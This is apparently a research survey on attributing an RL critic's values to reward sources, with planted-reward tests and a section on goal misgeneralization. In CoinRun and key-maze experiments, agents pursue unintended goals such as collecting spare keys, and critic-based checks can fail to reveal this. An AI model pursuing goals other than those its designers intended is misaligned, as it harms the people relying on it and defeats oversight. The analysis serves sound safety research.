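A network critic's values also can't be divided exactly among the rewards in its log, as they can with least-squares learning, because its output needn't be proportional to those rewards. Doubling one reward may not double its effect on V(K), and a network trained only on zero rewards may still output something other than 0. An experimenter could train copies with all the rewards scaled from zero up to their full size and average the sensitivity of V(K) to each reward across the copies, as integrated gradients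 do for features. Multiplying each reward by its average sensitivity would give contributions that add up to the difference in V(K) between the critic and its zero-reward copy, but this would take many training runs.

### When the agent collects its own data

Most of these calculations keep the log fixed, but an agent that learns online would have collected different data if an early reward had been different. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* compares replaying the fixed log with what it calls a conditional intervention, in which history stays the same up to the altered event and the learner then collects new data.

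Let $h$ be the history up to that event, $c$ a possible continuation, and $F$ any number calculated from the finished learner, which could be V(K). If the event gets slightly more or less influence on learning, the two effects are related by

$$\text{effect with new data} = \text{average replay effect} + \sum_c \dot Q(c \mid h)\,F(h, c)$$

where $\dot Q(c \mid h)$ is the rate at which the probability of each continuation changes. The replay leaves out this last sum.

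The missing term can reverse the answer. Suppose an agent keeps returning to the first reward it finds. It finds the coin first and never tries the chest, so V(K) settles near 5.4. If we set the first coin reward to zero and replay the log, V(K) ends slightly lower. If we instead run the agent again from that point, the coin appears worthless, so the agent looks elsewhere and finds the chest, and V(K) rises to 9. The first coin reward slightly raised V(K) given the logged experience, but it also kept the agent from finding the chest and reaching a higher value. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that such reversals can occur even in a problem with two actions and two rounds.

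More replays don't solve the problem in general. Two environments can match in the original probability of every possible continuation and in the result of replaying each one, yet differ in how the data would respond to a changed learner. The paper proves that the original data can be enough if the learner affects its future only through its actions. The explainer then gives more weight to continuations that the altered policy would have made more likely. This works only if every continuation open to the altered agent had some chance of occurring originally. The agent that never tried the chest fails this condition, so reweighting its log can't reveal the 9.

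The gap can also be small. In a two-action problem with a small learning rate and a policy that keeps trying both actions, it shrinks with the square of the learning rate. In the *RL-IF* experiments, ignoring the effect on data collection changed the scores by no more than 0.001, but those experiments covered only two rounds of training. An early reward that changes an agent's behavior for a thousand episodes could have a much larger effect.

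The existing methods differ in what they change, in how they treat later data and in what they explain:

| Method | What it changes | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares weights | One reward | Fixed log | Critic's value |
| *D'BEAST* | Updates or only their penalties | Fixed log | Choice between actions, from Q-values |
| Gottesman and colleagues | One step, deleted | Fixed dataset | Value estimate for a proposed policy |
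| Deshmukh and colleagues | A cluster of trajectories, deleted | Fixed dataset | Policy's action |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | A group of experiences, masked | Original replay buffer | Critic's error and policy's return |
| Hu and colleagues | One record in a round | Same round only | Policy's action or estimated return |
| *RL-IF* | One record | Later rounds, with or without the effect on new data | Policy's estimated return |

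Only the least-squares weights and *D'BEAST* can change a reward while keeping the rest of the experience. The methods that work with neural networks all remove or downweight whole experiences, so none yet measures how much each past reward contributed to a network critic's value.

Reward provenance concerns the training run that took place, so the matching counterfactual changes one reward in that run's log and keeps everything else the same. A designer deciding whether to keep a reward in the next version of a game needs a different counterfactual, in which the agent trains again without that reward. The result can vary from run to run, since an agent may or may not happen to find the chest, so the designer would have to train several agents and compare their average values.

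## Testing attributions where the reward sources are known

A trained critic doesn't come with a list of the rewards behind its values, so there is usually nothing to check an attribution against. An experimenter who builds the environment can supply the true attribution. A test needs a planted reward source, its true share of the value in each test state, an explanation method without access to those shares, and a score for how far the method's shares are from the true ones. Few tests of critics have all four, and the ones that do cover methods that are given a list of reward events in advance.

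### Three answer keys

The true share depends on which question the method is supposed to answer. In a small environment, the experimenter can solve the Bellman equation separately for each source $c$, using only that source's expected rewards $r_c$:

$$V_c = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r_c$$

This key answers the question about outcomes. It is calculated without the critic, so a method that faithfully reports the critic's forecast loses points when the critic is wrong.

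A component critic, with one output per source, provides an answer key for the forecast question. If the critic is linear and all its weights start at zero, the components always add up to its estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. The key is still exact when the critic's features come from a large frozen network, so it isn't limited to small tables. If the whole network is learning, the experimenter can train separate components and then hide them, as in the test proposed for student networks. But this training may keep the sources apart in the hidden layers, making them easier to find than in an ordinary critic.

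Replaying the training log with one source's rewards set to zero gives the third key, for the provenance question. *D'BEAST* does this with its penalties. For a linear critic with a fixed policy, the replay and the component critic give the same total for each source, but only the replay can separate the first hundred chest openings from the rest.

Random differences between a neural network's training runs can hide the effect of a small change. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment in which the spread of outputs was almost the same whichever single example was removed. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero, and detecting the effects required averaging over a very large number of runs. Setting a whole reward source to zero is a bigger change and should be easier to detect.

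The feature question doesn't need any of these keys, because editing the input and running the frozen critic answers it directly.

### A chest with a statue beside it

To see how the scoring works, we can enlarge the running example. The numbers here are an illustration, not experimental results. After taking the coin, the agent now walks one step further to a pearl worth 4. A statue always stands beside the chest, and the agent touches it in the same step in which it tries the chest. Touching the statue pays nothing. The true shares are:

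| State | Value | Chest | Coin | Pearl | Statue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, with the key | 8.82 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 0 |
| The same room without the key | 4.32 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 0 |
| At the coin | 9.6 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | 0 |

If $\hat V_c$ is the share that a method gives to source $c$, the share error is

$$E = \frac{\sum_c |\hat V_c - V_c|}{2\sum_c |V_c|}$$

When no share is negative and the totals match, this is the fraction of the value credited to the wrong source. Rank agreement is the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true orderings, which is 1 if they are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Three possible attributions for K score as follows:

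| Attribution | Chest | Coin | Pearl | Statue | Share error | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly correct | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Plausible but wrong | 2.25 | 2.7 | 1.62 | 2.25 | 25.5% | 0.32 |
| Split by size of reward | 4.41 | 2.65 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.6% | 1 |

As an account of rewards, the second attribution wrongly assigns a quarter of the value to the statue. Its parts still sum to the correct total, and it seems plausible because the statue reliably marks where the agent finds the chest. It could also be a correct feature attribution for a network whose output depends on both objects.

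The third attribution ignores the critic's forecast and divides the value in the ratio 10 to 6 to 4. It scores better at K than the nearly correct method, but in the room without the key its error is 50 percent, because it gives half the value to a chest the agent can't open. A test therefore needs states where the shares differ from one state to another, and it should include the score of a simple baseline like this one.

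The experimenter also has to check that the critic learned about the planted source. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, recommends reporting the model's accuracy for this reason. If a critic never learned that the pearl gives reward, a method that gives the pearl no credit may describe that critic correctly.

### Moving, matching and shuffling the rewards

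Suppose the experimenter moves the reward of 10 from opening the chest to touching the statue with the key in hand. The true shares at K are now 0 for the chest and 4.5 for the statue. As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, training can produce an identical critic, so a method that has only the critic must give the same answer in both worlds. The share error between the two sets of true shares is 51 percent, so the method's average error over the two worlds can't be below 25.5 percent. No answer has a lower average error than splitting the credit equally between the chest and the statue, as the "plausible but wrong" attribution does.

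A log of reward amounts would also be the same in both worlds, so it wouldn't help. The method would need the reward code, or a room where the chest and statue stand apart and the experimenter records the reward from each. To compare methods fairly, experimenters have to state what information each one received.

Other changes alter the critic. If the chest and coin swap rewards, the chest's share at K falls to 2.7 and the coin's rises to 4.5, and a good attribution should show this. If the experimenter shuffles all the rewards among the steps of the log and retrains, the values will depend mainly on how many steps remain. If a method still gives the chest half the value, its output must depend on something other than what the critic learned.

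A different error can appear when there is no pearl and the chest and coin each give a reward of 10. If the agent chooses between them at random, each should be credited with 4.5. If the agent can choose freely and adapts when a source disappears, V(K) is 9 with both sources and still 9 with only one, so removing one at a time credits neither. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that judge the urgency of medical cases. When a patient had both a continuous seizure and signs of shock, either was enough for the model to call the case urgent. Removing single words made the second sign look less important than it was, while methods that removed groups of words identified both. The paper's benchmark also checks whether each model follows the planted rules, which four of the larger models did in 88.4 to 96.5 percent of cases.

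### What random-weight tests have found

Replacing a network's learned weights with random ones is an easier control, since it doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this to image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same, so they couldn't be explaining what the network had learned. They looked like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a model nor training data.

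With integrated gradients, the method used on the CoinRun critic, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately. A comparison that ignores sign would miss this change, which matters for a critic because the sign shows whether an input raises or lowers the predicted value. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Integrated gradients still produced maps that an analyst could mistake for legitimate ones.

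Later work has qualified these verdicts. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and notes that integrated gradients pass if the test keeps the signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results depend on the task. It trains networks on images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, to label one and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation passes this version. Passing also doesn't show that a method is correct, because its split of credit between the chest and the statue could change completely when the weights are randomized and still be wrong for the trained critic.

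Huber and colleagues ran random-weight tests on Atari agents and found that the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended only weakly on the output layer's weights. This was apparently because the version Huber and colleagues tested combines the changes in all the action outputs. Using only the chosen action's output largely fixed the problem. A critic has a single output, so its maps may not have had this problem.

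They also tested how well the maps identify the pixels that matter for the state's value. They started with a fully obscured screen, uncovered pixels in the map's order of importance, and measured how quickly the agent's Q-value recovered. In Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches of the screen scored 3.08 when black hid the remaining pixels, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When random noise hid them instead, the same maps scored 0.54 and random maps scored 0.85. The ranking changed with the way the experimenters obscured the screen, which is a good reason to prefer tests where the correct attribution is known.

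Random weights are also a useful control when interpreting a critic's features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language models and found that the features received automatic interpretability ratings similar to those from trained models. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that a critic learned them.

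### A hidden state with an exact answer

*When Does Reward Teach State?*, by James Allchin (July 2026), is the closest study to a planted-reward test of a probe, but it plants a hidden state rather than a reward. Allchin trains agents to control a small machine with a few internal states. In one version, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and receives a reward of 1 only if the machine ends in an accepting state.

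Allchin can calculate the best achievable success rate exactly and knows the true state at every step. He trains a linear probe to read the state from the policy's hidden features. To rule out the possibility that the network is too small, he also trains the same kind of network to predict the state directly, and it reaches an accuracy of 1.00.

He tested 153 newly generated machines, with five training runs each. For 106 of them, the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. This happened for 86 of the 103 machines in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, and for 20 of the other 50. Most of the agents trained on these 106 machines also earned little reward, and only 2 of the machines had agents that reached 85 percent of the best achievable success rate.

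Reward couldn't show why agents performed poorly. Across nine tasks where agents clearly fell short of the best success rate, the probe beat guessing by 3 to 65 percentage points. Some agents had not learned the state, while others encoded it in their features and still acted poorly.

Allchin then edited the features along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent's action changed as the machine's rules predicted. On one task where the state was easy to read, the edits worked in 4 to 47 percent of cases across five training runs, compared with 4 to 7 percent for edits of the same size in random directions. In two of the five runs, they did no better than random edits. In seven policies that he had trained on an extra prediction task, the edits worked in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random directions.

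The study has one kind of reward and probes the policy, so it doesn't test a value attribution. One could extend the design to do so by giving two accepting states different rewards. Each accepting state's share of the value would then be its reward times the probability of ending there, with any discount applied.

### Benchmarks that score other things

Most benchmarks for explanations in reinforcement learning measure actions or performance. *XRL-Bench* (2024) hides the state features that an explanation marks as important and compares the agent's outputs before and after. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common variant that measures the drop in the agent's performance. In the chest example, hiding the statue could confuse the agent and lower its score, which would count in favour of an explanation that credits the statue.

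*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of known rewards. Its benchmark uses three Crafter agents trained with different reward rules, one favouring diamonds, one a large inventory and one leaving monsters alone. A language model explains an agent's behaviour, and another turns the explanation into five predictions about what the agent would do in edited states. The benchmark then runs the agent in those states to check the predictions.

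A language model without any explanation tools scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness. Asking a model to reflect on its draft gave a faithfulness score of 0.18. Kim and colleagues' method, which tests each claim against the agent before including it, scored 0.46. The predictions are about actions, but the same procedure could predict how the critic's value would change.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a coding agent uses an explanation method to repair a faulty reinforcement learning agent. One planned fault cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. The design includes a baseline with no explanation method and a control that describes the fault to the coding agent. There are no results yet. The benchmark would measure usefulness rather than faithfulness, because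 an unfaithful explanation could still prompt the coding agent to look in the right file.

The scoring rule can also be wrong. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied methods that look for the part of a language model responsible for a behaviour. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the candidate that reproduced the behaviour less well. Before using a score on a critic, an experimenter could construct good and bad attributions and check that the good ones score higher.

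### When people find a wrong answer convincing

In the Ms. Pacman user study, saliency maps did worse than the reward summaries. Participants identified the agent's goal correctly 22.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than they would have by guessing. Towers and colleagues found that the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, participants most often chose eating dots as the goal of the agent trained to lose a life. Confident answers were right only 23.9 percent of the time.

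Descriptions of the agent's next action were worse in that people's accuracy fell as their confidence rose. Of the 48 answers people were very confident in, 20.8 percent were right. Across the explanation methods, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correspond to how often they were right.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with bars showing the agent's predicted rewards of each type. Of the 124 participants, only those who saw both kinds of explanation understood the agent significantly better than the control group. Known goals make such studies much more informative than satisfaction ratings, but accuracy in a user study doesn't measure the share error.

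### Methods without a planted-reward test

Component critics and event explainers have passed comparisons with exact answers in small environments, and belief maps have reproduced a known Q-table. For the other main methods, there seems to be no published test against planted reward shares in a critic:

| Method | Closest existing test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Planted pixels that an Atari actor copies | Whether bright regions match reward sources |
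| Edited inputs | Expected orderings of values in Crafter | How much of a value each reward supplies |
| Hidden-layer attribution | Collisions after weight edits in CoinRun | Whether unit shares match reward shares |
| Shapley values of features | Exact feature shares in small games | Any division among rewards |
| Probes | The hidden-automaton study | Whether the critic uses a forecast for each reward |
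| Decomposed student networks | Comparison with the teacher's scores and Q-values | Whether the student matches the teacher's own split |
| Gradient-based data attribution | Retraining without groups of records | Effects on a state's value |

The retraining tests in the last row are a reason for caution. In *RL-IF*'s comparison on the simulated robot Ant, TracIn's result had a spread of 0.102, almost twice its average, so TracIn may have done no better than chance. In a lunar landing game, some experiences looked harmful within a single round of training but helped the agent in the long run.

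Provenance tests can borrow a design from research on language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) plants invented facts in the training data, so the documents that state a fact are its only possible source. The benchmark separately varies the number of facts, repeated statements and distracting documents. Repetition and distractors both make attribution less accurate. A critic's log is full of both, since an agent may open the same chest thousands of times and pass the same statue each time.

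### Would success carry over to large critics?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that simple planted tests are most informative when methods fail. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

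When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool used to examine their internals. In the other cases, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues conclude that methods that perform poorly in such a favourable setting are unlikely to work on harder problems.

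That argument is weaker for critics. In CoinRun, hidden features became readable only when the network trained on thousands of levels. A critic in a tiny planted world may memorise its rooms and never form a detector for the chest, so a method that relies on finding detectors could fail there but still work on a larger critic. Varying the rooms would reduce this problem.

Success in a small world is also limited evidence that a method will work on a large critic. A method that separates the rewards from four objects in a grid might fail when the critic combines thousands of reward events, or when the rewards come from another neural network that outputs a single score with no list of sources.

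An experimenter can also plant a reward in a large system. They freeze the policy and train two new critics on its experience, one with the original rewards and one with a small bonus added for a chosen event. Because the policy is frozen, the bonus doesn't change how often the event occurs. If the discounted count of the event averages 3 over repeated runs from a state and the bonus is 0.5, the bonus's true share of that state's value is 1.5. The difference between the two critics' values shows whether the second critic learned this share. The experimenter then checks whether the attribution method also assigns 1.5 to the bonus. This test doesn't require knowing the share of any other reward.

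This would test the method at full scale, but only for one reward that the experimenter chose and a fixed policy. The original critic learned while its policy was improving, and some of its early rewards may have come from behaviour the finished agent no longer shows. Testing whether a method can trace those rewards would require adding the bonus before the original training run and keeping the complete log.

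## Detecting instrumental values that have become intrinsic

In the running example, a key is worth something to the agent only because it opens the chest. That is an instrumental value, the value a thing has for the reward it leads to. An intrinsic value is one that a thing keeps when it no longer leads to reward. People who worry that an agent has come to treat a means as an end might hope to find the evidence in its critic, by this argument:

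1. A purely instrumental value should fall when the thing no longer leads to reward.
2. Attribution can show whether the critic's value for the thing has fallen.
3. So attribution can reveal values that have become intrinsic.

Each premise holds only under certain conditions. Even where both hold, the conclusion concerns the critic, and the agent may act on something else.

### A change the critic can see

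The first premise is true of accurate values, but a critic's values are only estimates. If someone secretly empties the chest, a frozen critic still returns 7.2 for K, whatever it has learned, because its input hasn't changed. A secret change therefore can't distinguish instrumental values from intrinsic ones.

A fair test changes something visible in the state, for example by leaving the chest open and empty. The training data also needs to include open chests. If every chest in training was closed and full, the critic's output for an open one depends on which training states the image happens to resemble.

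The test should also measure what the key adds rather than the total, because an empty chest can lower the value of a room for reasons that have nothing to do with keys. Let $W_1$ be the key's worth beside a full chest and $W_0$ its worth beside an empty one:

$$W_1 = V(\text{key, full}) - V(\text{no key, full}), \qquad W_0 = V(\text{key, empty}) - V(\text{no key, empty})$$

With accurate values, $W_1$ is 7.2 − 2.7 = 4.5 and $W_0$ is 2.7 − 2.7 = 0. Suppose a critic instead gives 4.2 to the room with a key and an empty chest. Then $W_0$ is 4.2 − 2.7 = 1.5, so the key still adds value with nothing to open, even though the room's value is 3 lower than the original 7.2. An attribution score for the key is a less direct measure than these four values, because credit for one feature can be assigned to another that always occurs with it, as happened with the coin and the wall in CoinRun.

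### A leftover value or a plain mistake

Training pushes a critic to predict reward, so the leftover 1.5 is a prediction error. The critic may simply overestimate every room with an object in it, or its training may have included very few empty chests. It makes sense to call the leftover value intrinsic only if it is specific to the key. An experimenter could check this by swapping the key for a useless object, such as a boot, and by repeating the test in many rooms.

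Another check is to keep training the critic. In a table with a step size of 0.5, each visit to the room halves the error, so five visits cut it from 1.5 to about 0.05. A tabular critic therefore can't keep an intrinsic value for a state it keeps visiting. A network can keep one for longer, because training on rooms where the key does open a chest raises the value again through the shared weights.

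Training corrects the actor less directly than the critic. If the actor picks up keys it doesn't need, the only pressure against the habit is the reward it loses, which may be no more than the loss from a short delay.

### The coin that moved

The best-known evidence on this question comes from CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The coin still had some effect on the agents' behaviour, since they missed it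 less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

The team also applied the attribution tools from the 2020 CoinRun study to the altered levels. The coin had received positive attribution in ordinary levels, but most of this disappeared when the coin was moved. One direction in the hidden layer had also clearly detected coins, whereas in the altered levels several directions mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team considered these results inconclusive. A plot of the value over one episode was clearer. The value may have risen a little near the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view.

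Applying the detection argument mechanically to these results would lead to the wrong conclusions. The coin's attribution fell, which suggests a means that no longer led to reward, but the coin still gave the full reward of 10. The wall kept its value, which suggests an end in itself, but the wall had never been a means to anything, because touching it earned nothing and the coin would have given its reward without it. The critic's value for the wall is an ordinary mistake, made because the critic had never seen the end of a level without a coin.

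### Hilton's objections

Jacob Hilton, the first author of the 2020 study, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections were about the attributions.

The 2020 network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the altered levels came from a later version without the shaded squares that show the agent's speed. The images from the altered levels therefore differed from the training images in more than the position of the coin.

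Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the most important directions and to measure their attribution. The original coin direction might still have had some attribution in those levels, but too little to be chosen. Choosing the directions in ordinary levels and measuring their attribution in the altered ones would settle this.

Even a real drop in attribution could have two causes, because an attribution multiplies an activation by an average slope. The activation could fall because the network no longer recognises the coin in its new place, or the slope could fall because the network still recognises the coin but gives it no value. Only a fall in the slope would be evidence about what the critic values. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

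The strongest evidence about the critic is the 2022 paper's finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the value. It avoids these problems because it did not depend on choosing directions, and the agents had trained on the later version of the game.

### Where the actor leaves the critic behind

The team then changed the end wall so that the agent could run through it. The critic gave its highest values when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. If it had been pursuing what its critic valued, it would have stopped beside the wall or come back. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall.

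So an attribution that correctly traced the critic's high values to the wall would have led people to predict the wrong behaviour every time, even though the actor and critic shared most of their network.

An actor and critic with separate networks could differ more than a pair that shares one. In the Procgen games, Garcin and McInroe found that a separate critic's representation held 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared representation did, while a separate actor's held 20 percent less. If a critic recognises its training levels, its values in an edited level may mainly reflect that the level is unfamiliar, which would make them a poor guide to what the actor will do there.

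The actor's behavior sometimes agrees with the critic's values. In Crafter, where walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty, Naderi and colleagues found that the critic's value was negative in 71.84 percent of the states just before the agent walked into lava. In those states, ending the episode is the better option by the critic's estimate. Whether the actor follows the critic needs to be measured for each agent, and the permeable wall is a good model for how to do it.

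### The agent that gathered spare keys

Another experiment in the 2022 paper relates more closely to the worry about means and ends. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and gives a reward, but picking up a key gives no reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys in the test were useless.

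The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward and gained it nothing. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it collected rewards.

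It is tempting to say that keys had become intrinsically valuable, but training had given the agent no reason to tell a useful key from a spare one. Let $k$ be the number of keys left, in the maze or in the inventory, and $c$ the number of unopened chests. If each chest pays 1 and we ignore discounting, the most the agent can still earn is the smaller of the two numbers, $\min(k, c)$. Compare this with a critic that only counts keys:

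| State | Best possible return | Key-counting critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | 3 | 3 |
| Training: 1 key, 4 chests | 1 | 1 |
| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 6 |
| Test: 2 keys, 1 chest | 1 | 2 |
| Test: 1 key, no chest | 0 | 1 |

Each opening removes one key and one chest, so a training level that starts with more chests than keys stays that way. The key-counting critic is therefore exactly right throughout training, and more training on the same levels would not correct it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

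### What is one more key worth when no chest is left?

The experiment showed what the actor does. The team's analysis of a critic covered only CoinRun, so it remains open whether the critic in the key maze also overvalued spare keys. A test could go like this:

1. Freeze the critic and collect states from many mazes.
2. Make three versions of each state: one with more chests than keys, one with a single chest and a key already in hand, and one with no chest.
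3. Add one key to the inventory in each version and record how much the value changes.
4. Run the policy many times from every version, with and without the extra key, to find the true change in return.
5. Repeat the third step with a useless object in place of the key.

An accurate critic should assign the extra key a clearly positive value in the first version and zero in the other two. The key-counting critic would add 1 in all three. If the game ends when the last chest opens, the version with no chest never occurs in play, so the single-chest version is better evidence.

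The extra key goes into the inventory because a key on the floor could change the agent's route. Suppose the agent already holds a key, stands 10 steps from the only chest and takes a 20-step detour for any extra key it sees. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1, the state's value is 0.90 without an extra key on the floor and 0.74 with one. An accurate critic would therefore lower its estimate by 0.16 when the extra key appears there.

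This is a serious problem for the detection argument. The actor in this example pursues keys for their own sake, or at least behaves exactly as if it did, but the critic's values don't show it. A critic predicts the reward that the agent's behaviour will bring, not the behaviour's goal. The more accurate the critic, the less it will overvalue a useless thing that the actor chases. The fourth step therefore has a second use, because the same runs show how much the agent gives up for keys it can't use.

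### How much contrary experience an agent needs

If an agent fails because its training never included spare keys, the obvious remedy is to include some. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how rare such levels can be before the remedy stops working.

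A level is distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy.

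Their alternative is to train against an adversary that picks the levels. The adversary looks for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy actually gets:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level. A policy that ignores the true goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary chooses those levels even if they were rare at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

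With ordinary training, agents in a key maze and in a maze with cheese usually in one corner misgeneralised until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In a third game, with cheese on a dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Training with an adversary with access to the best possible return on each level worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

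The key maze was the hardest case for a realistic adversary, which has to estimate the best possible return from the highest return it has seen. High returns rarely happen by chance when a level has 10 keys and only 3 chests, so the estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

These levels would also suit the critic test. An experimenter could train agents with different shares of spare-key levels and measure both the critic's value for a spare key and how many the agent collects. If the critic's error disappears at a much lower share than the habit of collecting spare keys does, the critic test could find no error in an agent that still has the habit.

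### When the reward itself treats a means as an end

In all of these experiments the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. A designer can also put the confusion into the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how little confusion it takes. They consider a stand-in reward $\hat r$ that mixes the true reward $r$ with $V_*$, the value of each state under the best policy:

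$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number makes no difference. The fraction $\beta$ measures how much the designer has confused reward with value.

The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives −1, and the terminal state gives a large reward $M$. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ on each step. From the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the terminal state, which always leads back to the common state. The best policy is to always try to move to the next state, and the worst is to stay in the instrumental state and receive −1 on every step.

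With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that keeps moving earns 0.97 per step on average, because it spends most of its time in the common state. If the designer sets the reward for being in the instrumental state to 5, a twentieth of the terminal reward, then moving on earns 1.03 per step under the designer's reward and staying earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

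Even 5 is far more than is needed. Relative to the common state, the terminal state has a value of 99, and the instrumental state has a value of 97 because it is only one step from the big reward. With these numbers, a $\beta$ of just over 0.02 is enough to make the worst policy look best. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

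Potential shaping, the safe kind of extra reward that Ng and colleagues described, doesn't have this flaw. It rewards increases in potential, so an agent that stays where it is can't get the same reward again.

An instrumental value can be confused with an intrinsic one when a system learns its reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people judge only the rewards within a clip, but they tend to prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. They also give a real example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

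The paper's theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that real rewards are unlikely to fit its definition exactly. It predicts problems when an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can often revisit high-value, low-reward states.

A critic trained on such a reward would pass every check for error. It would give the top rung a high value, and staying there in simulation would indeed earn a lot of the learned reward. An attribution that traced the value to rewards at the top rung would also be faithful. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the learned reward with what the designers wanted.

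### Recent attempts to read goals from agents

Some of the most systematic recent work on learned goals studies agents' choices rather than their critics. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different shape. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. With a single score per object for each agent, they could predict the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the pairs held out from fitting.

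Features of the first goal often still attracted the agents after the second stage, although they no longer brought any reward. The second-stage mazes in this comparison contained only the new goal, so the agents had no chance to learn that the old one had stopped being rewarded. The lasting attraction may therefore only look like a means or an end that has outlived its reward.

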